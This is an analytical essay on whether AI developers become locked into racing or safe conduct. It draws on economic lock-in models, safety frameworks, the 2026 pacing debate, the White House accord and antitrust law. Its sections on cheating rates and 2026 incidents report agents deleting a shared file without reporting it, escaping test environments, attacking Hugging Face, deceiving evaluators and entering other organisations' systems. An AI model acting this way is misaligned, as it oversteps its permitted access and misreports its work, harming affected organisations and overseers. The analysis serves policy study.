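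*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a race for artificial general intelligence in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm credibly commits to more safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. This positive feedback can produce two stable outcomes only if it is strong enough, and the paper's abstract mentions no second equilibrium.

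In the model, when there are enough firms, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This bad result doesn't require an unlucky start or mistrust between firms that would otherwise hold back.

An earlier model is more compatible with several outcomes. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that all competitors choose the same level of unsafe activity, and that only the most reckless of them determines whether a given level is an equilibrium. The wording suggests that more than one level can be an equilibrium. If so, changing the most reckless competitor could change which levels are equilibria.

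### Which assumptions produce two outcomes

| Assumption | Two outcomes possible | One outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Responses during the race | firms see rivals' progress and change speed | each lab fixes its research share at the start |
| Danger against the gain from speed | effective hazard between the two cutoffs | effective hazard outside them |
| Stopping | a firm can resume, or news of a stop is slow | stopping is permanent and visible at once |
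| Trust, when news of a stop is slow | intermediate | low |

The difference in the first row probably explains most of the disagreement between Fudenberg and Koh's September model and Gan's. The two models also differ in the number of firms, the source of profits and the way safety improves, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of responses. But Gan's payoffs suggest how much a response could change the outcome.

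If the value a lab keeps after losing the contest is set at 1, each lab can expect about 1.6 under the common rule, after allowing for discounting and the chance of catastrophe. A lab that raises its research share to 5% while the others stay at 0.06% can expect about 2.7, because it would very probably win the prize. If all three race, each can expect about 0.5.

Breaking the rule raises a lab's expected payoff by about 70% if its rivals never react, but lowers it by about 70% if they all start racing immediately. Labs that choose only once cannot threaten to race in response, so racing is the only outcome. If labs could watch one another and revise their choices every month, they might also be able to sustain the slow outcome, provided they noticed a breach early enough to respond.

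## Reading the developers' record for signs of lock-in

Modellers found the simulated stock market's two endings by running it many times, but nobody can rerun the years since 2023 for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Any evidence of lock-in among these developers has to come from a single history. Economists have argued for forty years about how to recognise lock-in from such evidence, most often using the typewriter keyboard as their example.

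In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), David explained why a keyboard layout from the 1870s outlasted the mechanical problems that had shaped it. Offices bought the machines that typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Typists' habits were harder to change than the keyboards, which manufacturers could alter cheaply. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work. If those results were right, offices used a worse keyboard for decades.

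*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputed the evidence for Dvorak's layout. The Navy report had measured the progress of its two groups of typists in different ways, and Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies. In a 1956 trial for the US General Services Administration, ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved less than typists who practised on QWERTY.

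This reply weakens the claim that QWERTY is inferior, but it doesn't show that the best keyboard won. David never defined path dependence as requiring an inferior outcome, so QWERTY may have won through early accidents and still be about as good as its rival.

*Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) draws a more useful distinction between three kinds of path dependence. In the first, past events determine which of several equally good options people use, which harms nobody. In the second, people regret a choice, but they could not have known better at the time and changing now would cost more than it gains. In the third, people could recognise a better option and reach it at an acceptable cost, but don't. Only the third kind causes a remediable loss. Suppose that moving every office to a new keyboard costs 100. Staying with QWERTY is sensible if the move would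 save 60. But if it would save 150 and every office is waiting for the others to go first, a government or a trade association could recover the loss.

The survival of a practice, even one that looks bad, therefore does not show that people are stuck with an inferior option. Anyone who claims that developers are locked in to racing in this harmful sense has to identify a better alternative, show that it is worth the cost of switching, and explain what keeps developers from switching.

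### Four explanations for a difference

Suppose two developers differ in how safely they behave. At least four explanations are possible, and they predict different things about what happens next.

| Explanation | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Different starts that have not yet evened out | The companies become more alike as time passes |
| Different incentives or methods | The difference lasts as long as the incentive or method does, and disappears when it changes |
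| A common outside cause | Companies change at about the same time, soon after the event, even if they do not copy one another |
| Two stable outcomes | Conduct recovers from small disturbances, but a large one shifts it lastingly, even after the cause has gone |

A claim that there are two stable outcomes also has to specify whether they apply to the whole market or to each company. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, the whole population ends up either mostly safe or mostly unsafe. The game does not predict that rivals in one market will go on behaving differently for years. Such a difference would have to come from lasting incentives or methods, or from feedback inside each company.

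If the industry as a whole has two stable outcomes, a switch between them would show up as all the leading developers changing course together. A common outside cause would produce the same pattern.

### Signs in a single history, and their false alarms

The most direct sign of lock-in is hysteresis, where a change outlasts its cause, because something else must then be sustaining the change. But slow adjustment can look the same. A company that closes a tenth of the remaining gap to its normal conduct each month still has 28% of the original gap left after a year. Another cause with the same effect may also have replaced the original one, which is easy to miss when laws and markets change every few months.

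Two separate groups of companies, one careful and one careless, would be another sign, but with so few companies, two such groups can easily appear by chance. If five companies had safety scores drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100, there would be a gap of at least 40 points between two neighbouring scores about 31% of the time. A real gap can also arise because the companies differ in kind. For example, companies that publish their models' weights face different problems from those that don't, and the two kinds might form separate groups for that reason.

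Ecologists and climate scientists also look for slower recovery from disturbances. In the one-variable model, where a is the tipping share, an industry near the safe end recovers from a small lapse at a rate of 1 − a. With a at 0.4, it recovers from half of the lapse in 1.2 units of time. With a at 0.9, shortly before the safe outcome disappears, the same recovery takes 6.9 units. If developers take longer to correct each successive safety failure, their standards might therefore be close to collapse.

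Kéfi and colleagues (2013) showed in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* that recovery from disturbances slows before gradual, reversible changes in systems without a second stable outcome, as well as before tipping points. Slower recovery is therefore evidence that the present state is weakening, but not of whether the change that follows will be reversible. A sudden shock can also push an industry across a tipping point with no slowing beforehand. Detecting slower recovery requires dozens of comparable measurements, and developers release too few models to supply them.

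Choosing a case because something dramatic happened in it makes false warning signs more likely. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that could collapse by chance, without first losing stability. When they kept only the runs that had collapsed, many showed the supposed warning signs anyway. Anyone who studies AI developers because of the events of 2026 runs the same risk.

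### Safety frameworks since 2023

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and applying safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic published the first major one, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. An evaluation group now called METR promoted the general idea that same month. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework* in December, and Google DeepMind with its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. All three define levels of dangerous capability in advance and attach safeguards to them. The sequence looks like one company setting an example and its rivals copying it.

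But governments were also asking for such documents at the time. Britain asked leading developers for their safety policies before its Bletchley summit of November 2023. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Google DeepMind published its first version four days before the Seoul summit. Its second version and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* came out in the week before the Paris summit. The summits explain these dates better than copying does, though copying may well explain why the contents are similar.

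Companies kept their safety frameworks after the Paris summit, but this is weak evidence of hysteresis because there was hardly a period when they faced no outside pressure to do so. In January 2026, a Californian law, SB 53, replaced the earlier pressure by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

Several of these documents let a company relax its safeguards because of what its rivals do.

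| Document | Condition | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is so reckless that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially, as an emergency response |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, which poses a serious risk | Lower its own required safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
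| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decide not to adopt some of its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, after confirming the change in risk and announcing the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's |

Meta's framework could have a similar effect without mentioning rivals' conduct, because its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Once a rival has released a model that is equally helpful for such an attack, Meta's model would no longer meet that condition.

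These clauses put positive feedback in writing, since carelessness by one company gives the others a reason to be less careful. In the earlier example of ten actors with a tipping share of 40%, the safe outcome collapsed only when seven lapsed at once. If every developer had such a clause and used it as soon as its terms allowed, a single careless rival would be enough to cause the collapse.

That is the worst case, because the clauses allow a company to relax its safeguards but don't require it to. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's would also dampen a chain of relaxations. Hysteresis depends on whether a company would restore its safeguards after the rival improved, and the clauses leave that open.

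Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Time* magazine reported that it also commits Anthropic to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. Under that commitment, the same feedback would push toward safety, because Anthropic would have to do more if a competitor overtook it.

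When a company rewrites its central safety promise and cites its rivals' behaviour as the reason, that is good evidence that the feedback has the right sign. It is much weaker evidence that the feedback is strong enough to produce two stable outcomes, because a policy document doesn't show how strong the feedback is. A company also has an incentive to blame its rivals for a change it wants for other reasons, such as the cost of delay.

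### How often the models cheat

Policies describe intentions, so they are worth comparing with how the companies' products behave. In December 2026, the start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its measures covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

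| Company | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The choice of models can easily create a false appearance of two stable outcomes. For example, a sample with one model from each of the four companies could include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of these cheat in less than 5% of runs and the other two in more than 50%. Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Neon moves Google from the high-cheating group to the edge of the low-cheating one.

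Google's models alone span 55 of the 62 percentage points between the best and worst models in the test. If the companies had settled into lasting differences, each company's models should resemble one another more than that. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon belong to different generations, so Google may have changed its methods between them. If so, whatever produced the 62.8% result had not locked Google in.

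Other companies' rates also vary from model to model. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Which company built a model still matters. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which is unlikely to be luck. Different training methods or different amounts of effort would explain this without any tipping point. The exact ranking is less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be much smaller than it looks.

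Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, but four models cheated more when told not to cheat. A company that gives its agents stricter instructions in daily use could therefore have safer products than its score suggests.

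Most importantly, these figures measure the behavior of models, and how often a model cheats doesn't reliably show how careful its developer is. To connect the two, Gray Swan would have to follow each company through several generations of models and record how the company responded to bad results.

### From alarm to accord in 2026

The autumn of 2026 is the strongest candidate for a change of course by the whole industry. As late as June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic, which he heads, and other safety advocates had mostly pressed for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs, though he already thought these measures were not enough. By September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One of his two reasons was that AI had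 been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

Fudenberg and Koh say that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

These statements followed a run of incidents. In July, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online in a British evaluation. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in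 which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

OpenAI then announced a delay that could cost it more than a statement of support would. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Altman put off the company's initial public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

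The delay would fit an industry that had begun to put caution ahead of money. It may have cost OpenAI little, though, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Basu also cites contrary evidence, a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems. The postponed share sale cannot establish whether the company normally acts with caution or dismisses such warnings.

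### What the White House accord covers

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes chips. Mascellino describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

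- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord mentions possible future laws but creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding. Gan points out that it has no penalties, sets no limit on how fast companies develop, and does not require them to publish audit results. In his model, signing it does not slow the race.

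The accord therefore commits companies to safety controls but not to pacing, so a company could comply fully and still race. This weakens the case for reading the autumn as a move to a new outcome, because Amodei had called for a slower pace and the signatories did not agree to one. Unpublished audits also give a company little reason to believe that its rivals are being careful, and in models where firms look ahead, pacing depends on that belief.

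The participants disagreed about what they had signed. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. OpenAI presented new products on the same day, including a personal assistant designed to work more independently.

There is little sign that releases have slowed since then. Gray Swan lists five new models from OpenAI and Google dated between 10 and 18 November. Work on these models must have begun well before the accord, so their release dates are a poor measure of pace, but they give no evidence that the industry has already changed course.

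### A new outcome or a response to the news

Rival companies made statements of support within weeks of one another. This could have happened because the industry was moving from one stable outcome to another, or because every company was reacting to the same frightening events that summer. The order of events fits the second explanation well, because the incidents came first and Amodei himself gave recent progress as a reason. Comparing companies that had incidents with companies that did not would hardly help tell the two explanations apart, because they all read the same news.

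The model of choice under social influence shows why we cannot choose between these readings from the autumn alone. Suppose alarming news gives every company in two industries a private reason for caution (βh = 0.3), then fades. In the first industry, companies follow each other weakly (βJ = 0.8), so there is only one stable outcome. In the second, they follow each other strongly (βJ = 1.5), and the industry starts in the more careless of its two stable outcomes.

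| Influence between companies | Careful before the news | Careful while it lasts | Careful after it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, one stable outcome | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Strong, two stable outcomes | 7% | 97% | 93% |

While the news lasts, a large majority of developers in both industries are careful. After it fades, one industry returns to its earlier share of careful developers and the other stays careful. The shares before the news also differ, but nobody measured how careful developers were in the spring of 2026 precisely enough to tell 7% from 50%. The model assumes a large group, so these percentages are only a guide for half a dozen companies.

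Even with strong influence, the news has to last nine rounds of decisions, which is how long the careful share takes to pass one half. If the news fades earlier, the industry slides back to the careless outcome, and an observer would see only a temporary rise in care. The industry with only one stable outcome would also relapse, so a relapse would not show that a second stable outcome was out of reach.

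The useful evidence would come from a period without serious incidents. If a year passed without one and companies still postponed commercial plans for safety, paid outside auditors and supported a slower pace, their caution would have continued after its original cause was gone.

Politics may prevent such a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws for the leading developers, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The essay appeared on 30 November, five weeks before the Democrats were due to take control of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The prospect of regulation alone gives every company an outside reason to look careful. If Congress passed such a law, developers might well become safer,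 but the law would be an ordinary explanation for their caution, and nobody could tell whether that caution would have lasted without it.

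## Where the comparison between markets and AI developers fails

A new law would change every AI developer's incentives at once, whereas the rules of the simulated stock market stay fixed for 5,000 periods. Developers can also talk to one another, but the simulated traders cannot. Some of the differences between markets and AI developers make it less likely that two developers will stay different from each other, but more likely that the whole industry will stay in one condition.

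### A handful of large companies

If each of the 10,000 traders in the simulated market tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the share of buyers would have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If five companies each tossed a coin to choose between two options, the standard deviation would be 22 points. Formulas that treat the share as a smooth quantity with a little noise therefore work well for the traders but badly for the companies.

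Developers also differ in size. Suppose five companies have 45%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the industry's computing power, and each chooses safety if companies with more than 40% of that power were safe in the period before. From an all-unsafe start, the largest company can make everyone safe by becoming safe itself. If the three smallest changed together, most companies would be safe for one period, but nobody would follow them because they have only 30% of the power. The largest company cannot undo the safe outcome alone, because the other four have 55%, which is enough to restore it. With a threshold of 60%, the largest company can end the safe outcome alone but cannot start it.

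A narrow vote on one company's board could decide how a whole industry behaves, whereas no single trader can move a price much. This makes similar industries more likely to reach different outcomes. It does not make those outcomes last, since small groups also tend to leave an outcome sooner. The result also need not be an accident of history, because a board has reasons for its vote, and someone who knew them might have predicted it.

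### Companies that can talk to one another

Unlike the simulated traders, developers can share information and make agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven forms of cooperation, including joint safety tests, incident reports, and an agreed pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. Some developers already cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot joint alignment evaluation in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also includes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, has a voluntary information-sharing scheme.

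Companies can talk to each other and agree to change course together, rather than wait a long time for several of them to do so by chance. In the earlier example of ten companies with a threshold of four, four could sign a pledge that binds them only once all four have signed. None of them would risk being the only careful company, and the other six would follow once the pledge took effect.

Anthropic has come close to offering such a pledge. The legal publication Lawfare quotes the company as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

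This kind of pledge can move companies from one stable outcome to another, but it cannot make an unstable outcome last, which is why pledges fail in Gan's model. If the safe outcome is stable and companies prefer it, communication between them makes the unsafe outcome much less durable, as long as they can legally make the agreement.

### The lawsuit over pacing

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts judge many joint projects by the "rule of reason", which weighs how much a project harms competition against how much it helps. An agreement simply to produce less, or to develop more slowly, is legally much riskier for the companies.

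Good intentions may not protect an agreement that limits competition from antitrust law. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers lost a Supreme Court case in which it defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of short opinions, thinks this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

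Fear of a lawsuit can also stop cooperation that a court would allow. Felstead argues that even unfounded worries may deter companies, and another article in Lawfare describes the same effect. Companies have had little official guidance to reassure them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complains that in its final weeks the previous administration withdrew the 2000 federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors and did not replace them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

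The calls for a slower pace led to a lawsuit. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September 2026, the day it appeared. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed to slow down and that slower progress reduces the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

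The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and object only to agreements to slow down. In a race with two stable outcomes, a company does not gain by slowing down alone but might gain if it and its rivals agreed to slow down together, which the plaintiffs' rule would forbid. If courts adopt the plaintiffs' view, companies will find it harder to stop racing.

Public statements would still give companies one way to influence each other. US courts generally require proof of an agreement, and rivals who merely react to one another's statements have not necessarily made one. It is debatable whether four executives who take the same position on the same day have done so.

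### Exemptions and guidance

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think the work had to wait for an exemption.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already proposed limited antitrust protection in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). According to a summary by Senator Schiff's office (2026), the bill would give a company sued for cooperating an affirmative defence if it could show that it acted in good faith and only to deal with a defined AI security risk. The summary mentions joint threat assessments, testing and safeguards. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill because it would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work of this kind.

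A general agreement to slow down would fit that defence poorly. An amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) comes closer to covering one because it provides for a "delay or limitation". Companies would have to tell the Attorney General and the FTC the specific security risk they were addressing and the extent of the restriction. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

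Opponents suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration seems to agree, judging by Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation.

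Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not say how many experts answered, so their replies are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law already allows companies to coordinate on safety more than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

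Even the more modest forms of cooperation could weaken a racing outcome. With joint tests and incident reports, companies would learn sooner what their rivals are doing, and in Fudenberg and Koh's main model, a shorter delay in learning this makes pacing easier to sustain. A joint pause could move the industry out of racing in a single step, but it is probably the hardest form of cooperation to defend in court.

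Governments can also change the payoffs. A rule that binds every developer removes the fear of being the only careful one, and a large enough penalty leaves only one stable outcome. Different rules in different countries could make their developers differ in safety for decades, but the cause would be the rules rather than path dependence.

### Conditions that change before anything settles

The simulated market keeps the same amount of money throughout, and the race game fixes the risk and the prize. But AI developers work under conditions that can change within months, as new capabilities appear, costs fall and legislatures act. Anthropic alone has gone through three main versions of its safety policy in two and a half years.

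A stable outcome can vanish before an industry reaches it. In the one-variable model, suppose the tipping point is 0.4, half of the developers start out safe, and one unit of time is three months. If nothing changes, the safe share reaches 79% after 18 months and 99% after three years. But if a new capability at 18 months makes racing so profitable that the tipping point rises to 1.1, each developer then does better by racing, however many others are safe. The safe share falls to 8% by three years from the start.

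Anyone who calculated the basins of attraction at the start would have predicted a safe industry. Such a prediction is reliable only if conditions stay constant for longer than the industry takes to settle, which is about three years here.

Changing conditions make any outcome less likely to last, but history still matters. If the tipping point returns to 0.4 after the three years, the industry stays unsafe because the safe share, at 8%, is far below it. If the same 18-month disturbance had begun at the three-year mark, the safe share would have fallen only from 99% to 98%, because there would have been few careless companies to copy, and the industry would have recovered. Both cases start with the same safe share, so the timing of the disturbance decides the outcome in this example.

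### Shared staff, research and models

The 50 simulated markets had no contact with one another, so a collapse in one could not affect the rest. AI developers, however, exchange people and ideas all the time. Researchers move between companies, and Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one away from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. Companies also publish research, and anyone can study and adapt a model whose weights are public. Some developers train their own models on the outputs of a rival's, a practice called distillation. Senator Schiff's office quotes a White House accusation that China has been distilling American models in "industrial-scale campaigns".

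An extension of the one-variable model gives a sense of how much exchange it takes to erase a difference. Let two companies each have an index of conduct between 0 (careless) and 1 (careful), with a tipping point of 0.5 inside each company. Each is also drawn towards the other's conduct at a rate k:

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)(x₁ − 0.5) + k(x₂ − x₁)

The second company follows the same equation with x₁ and x₂ swapped. Suppose that one starts near 1 and the other near 0.

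| Strength of exchange k | Where the two companies can remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 and 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| Above 0.083 | no lasting difference |

When exchange is above the limit, any small disturbance eventually sends both companies to the same end. Without exchange, a company near either end corrects small lapses at a rate of 0.5. Exchange only a sixth as strong as that correction is enough to remove the lasting difference between the companies.

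Shared inputs therefore make it less likely that one developer stays careful while another stays careless. But they don't stop both from being careless, and by linking companies, they make it more plausible that the whole industry will end up the same way.

A company that distils a rival's model gains capability but not the rival's security or testing staff. Its products can catch up, giving the rival more reason to hurry, while its own safety conduct stays the same.

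### Customers who can leave

Buyers in Arthur's model never switch. Lock-in through customers is much weaker if they can switch easily or use several products at once.

Replacing one language model with another is technically easy. Gray Swan ran the same tests on models from several companies, and one of Emergence AI's towns used several models at once. A business can also use more than one, for example by sending simple work to a cheap model and harder problems to a more capable one.

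These examples are tests rather than purchasing decisions, and a business may have higher switching costs if it has adapted its instructions to one model, trained its staff to use it or signed a long contract. Suppose that changing supplier costs 12 and the new model is worth 1 more per month, so the change pays for itself after a year. If the old supplier is likely to catch up in four months, the customer does better to stay. Frequent releases can therefore keep customers with their current supplier even when switching costs are moderate.

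If most customers can leave easily, a company's early lead and the safety practices that come with it are unlikely to become permanent. But easy switching can also increase the pressure on every developer to race. A developer that pauses for six months keeps 89% of its customers if it loses 2% of those remaining each month, but only 26% if it loses 20% each month. It could win them back just as quickly once it has a competitive model again, but a company that relies on the lost income may not be able to wait.

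### Safety is more than one number

A share price is a single number, but a developer's safety includes its testing, its security, the behaviour of its models and its pace, and one of these can improve while another gets worse. In late September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. OpenAI's security had failed and its pace had become more cautious within days of each other.

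If each of the four parts could settle at a high or a low level independently, there would be 16 possible combinations, and only two of them would be simply "safe" or "unsafe". An average score hides the differences between combinations. A company that scored 90 for testing and 10 for pace would have the same average as one with the opposite scores, but the two would need different remedies.

Some safety measures are easier to reverse than others. A company can end a pause in a day, while a secure data centre stays secure for years if somebody maintains it. Lock-in could therefore occur in security but not in the pace of development.

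More measures also mean more false alarms. The chance that five companies with random scores appear to fall into two groups rises from 31% with one measure to 77% with four independent ones. Anyone looking for two groups of developers should choose the measure before seeing the scores.

### One catastrophe for everybody

When one simulated market collapsed, the other 49 continued. But a severe enough accident at one AI developer could end the race for all of them, and a model that gives each developer a separate basin of attraction omits this possibility.

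Suppose that a careless developer has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. These numbers are purely illustrative. The chance that five developers get through ten years without a catastrophe is then:

| Careless developers | Ten years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 5 | 8% |

If one of five developers is careless, 80% are still careful, but much of the benefit of their care is lost. Total danger is therefore a better state variable here than the share of careful developers.

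An industry of four careful developers and one careless one also cannot last indefinitely. With these figures, a catastrophe would end it after about 19 years on average. The careful developers have a strong reason to change the careless one's conduct before then, by sharing safety methods or supporting a law that binds it. Shared danger therefore makes lasting differences between developers less likely, though a catastrophe could be what ends those differences.

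### Why early choices could still last

Many of these differences weaken the case for lock-in because companies, laws and technologies keep changing. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that this kind of change may end. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he replies to the view that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over a long enough time, as they mostly seem to have done in the past. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might remove three limits on past rulers, who eventually died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that would reliably pursue their aims after their deaths.

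MacAskill describes how a dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control over the police and the armed forces. The power would store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. Countries could enforce treaties in the same way if each could verify how the others' systems worked.

A group could secure its power for ever in stages. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. This works only if its position becomes safer quickly enough. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which cover about 10,000 years, and its chance of survival approaches zero as more stages follow. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10% and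 halves at every stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

The main objection is that the recipe for lock-in needs an AI whose goals stay fixed, and nobody else strong enough to interfere. Agents repeatedly escaped from test environments in 2026, so developers do not yet have that kind of control. MacAskill is also concerned mainly with the values of whoever holds power. He adopts a definition of lock-in as a moment after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, even if society keeps changing, so a developer's approach to testing could disappear within a decade without contradicting him.

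Early differences between developers could become lasting much sooner if AI systems do AI research. MacAskill expects that if AI rapidly improves AI, even a small lead could soon become decisive. Suppose each developer's capability grows at a percentage rate proportional to its current level. One developer's capability after t months is 1/(24 − t), and that of a rival one month ahead on the same curve is 1/(23 − t). The rival's lead is 4% at the start, 33% after 20 months and 100% after 22. Its capability would become infinite in month 23, which is impossible, so the example illustrates only how a lead could widen. Distillation and staff moving between developers could narrow it again.

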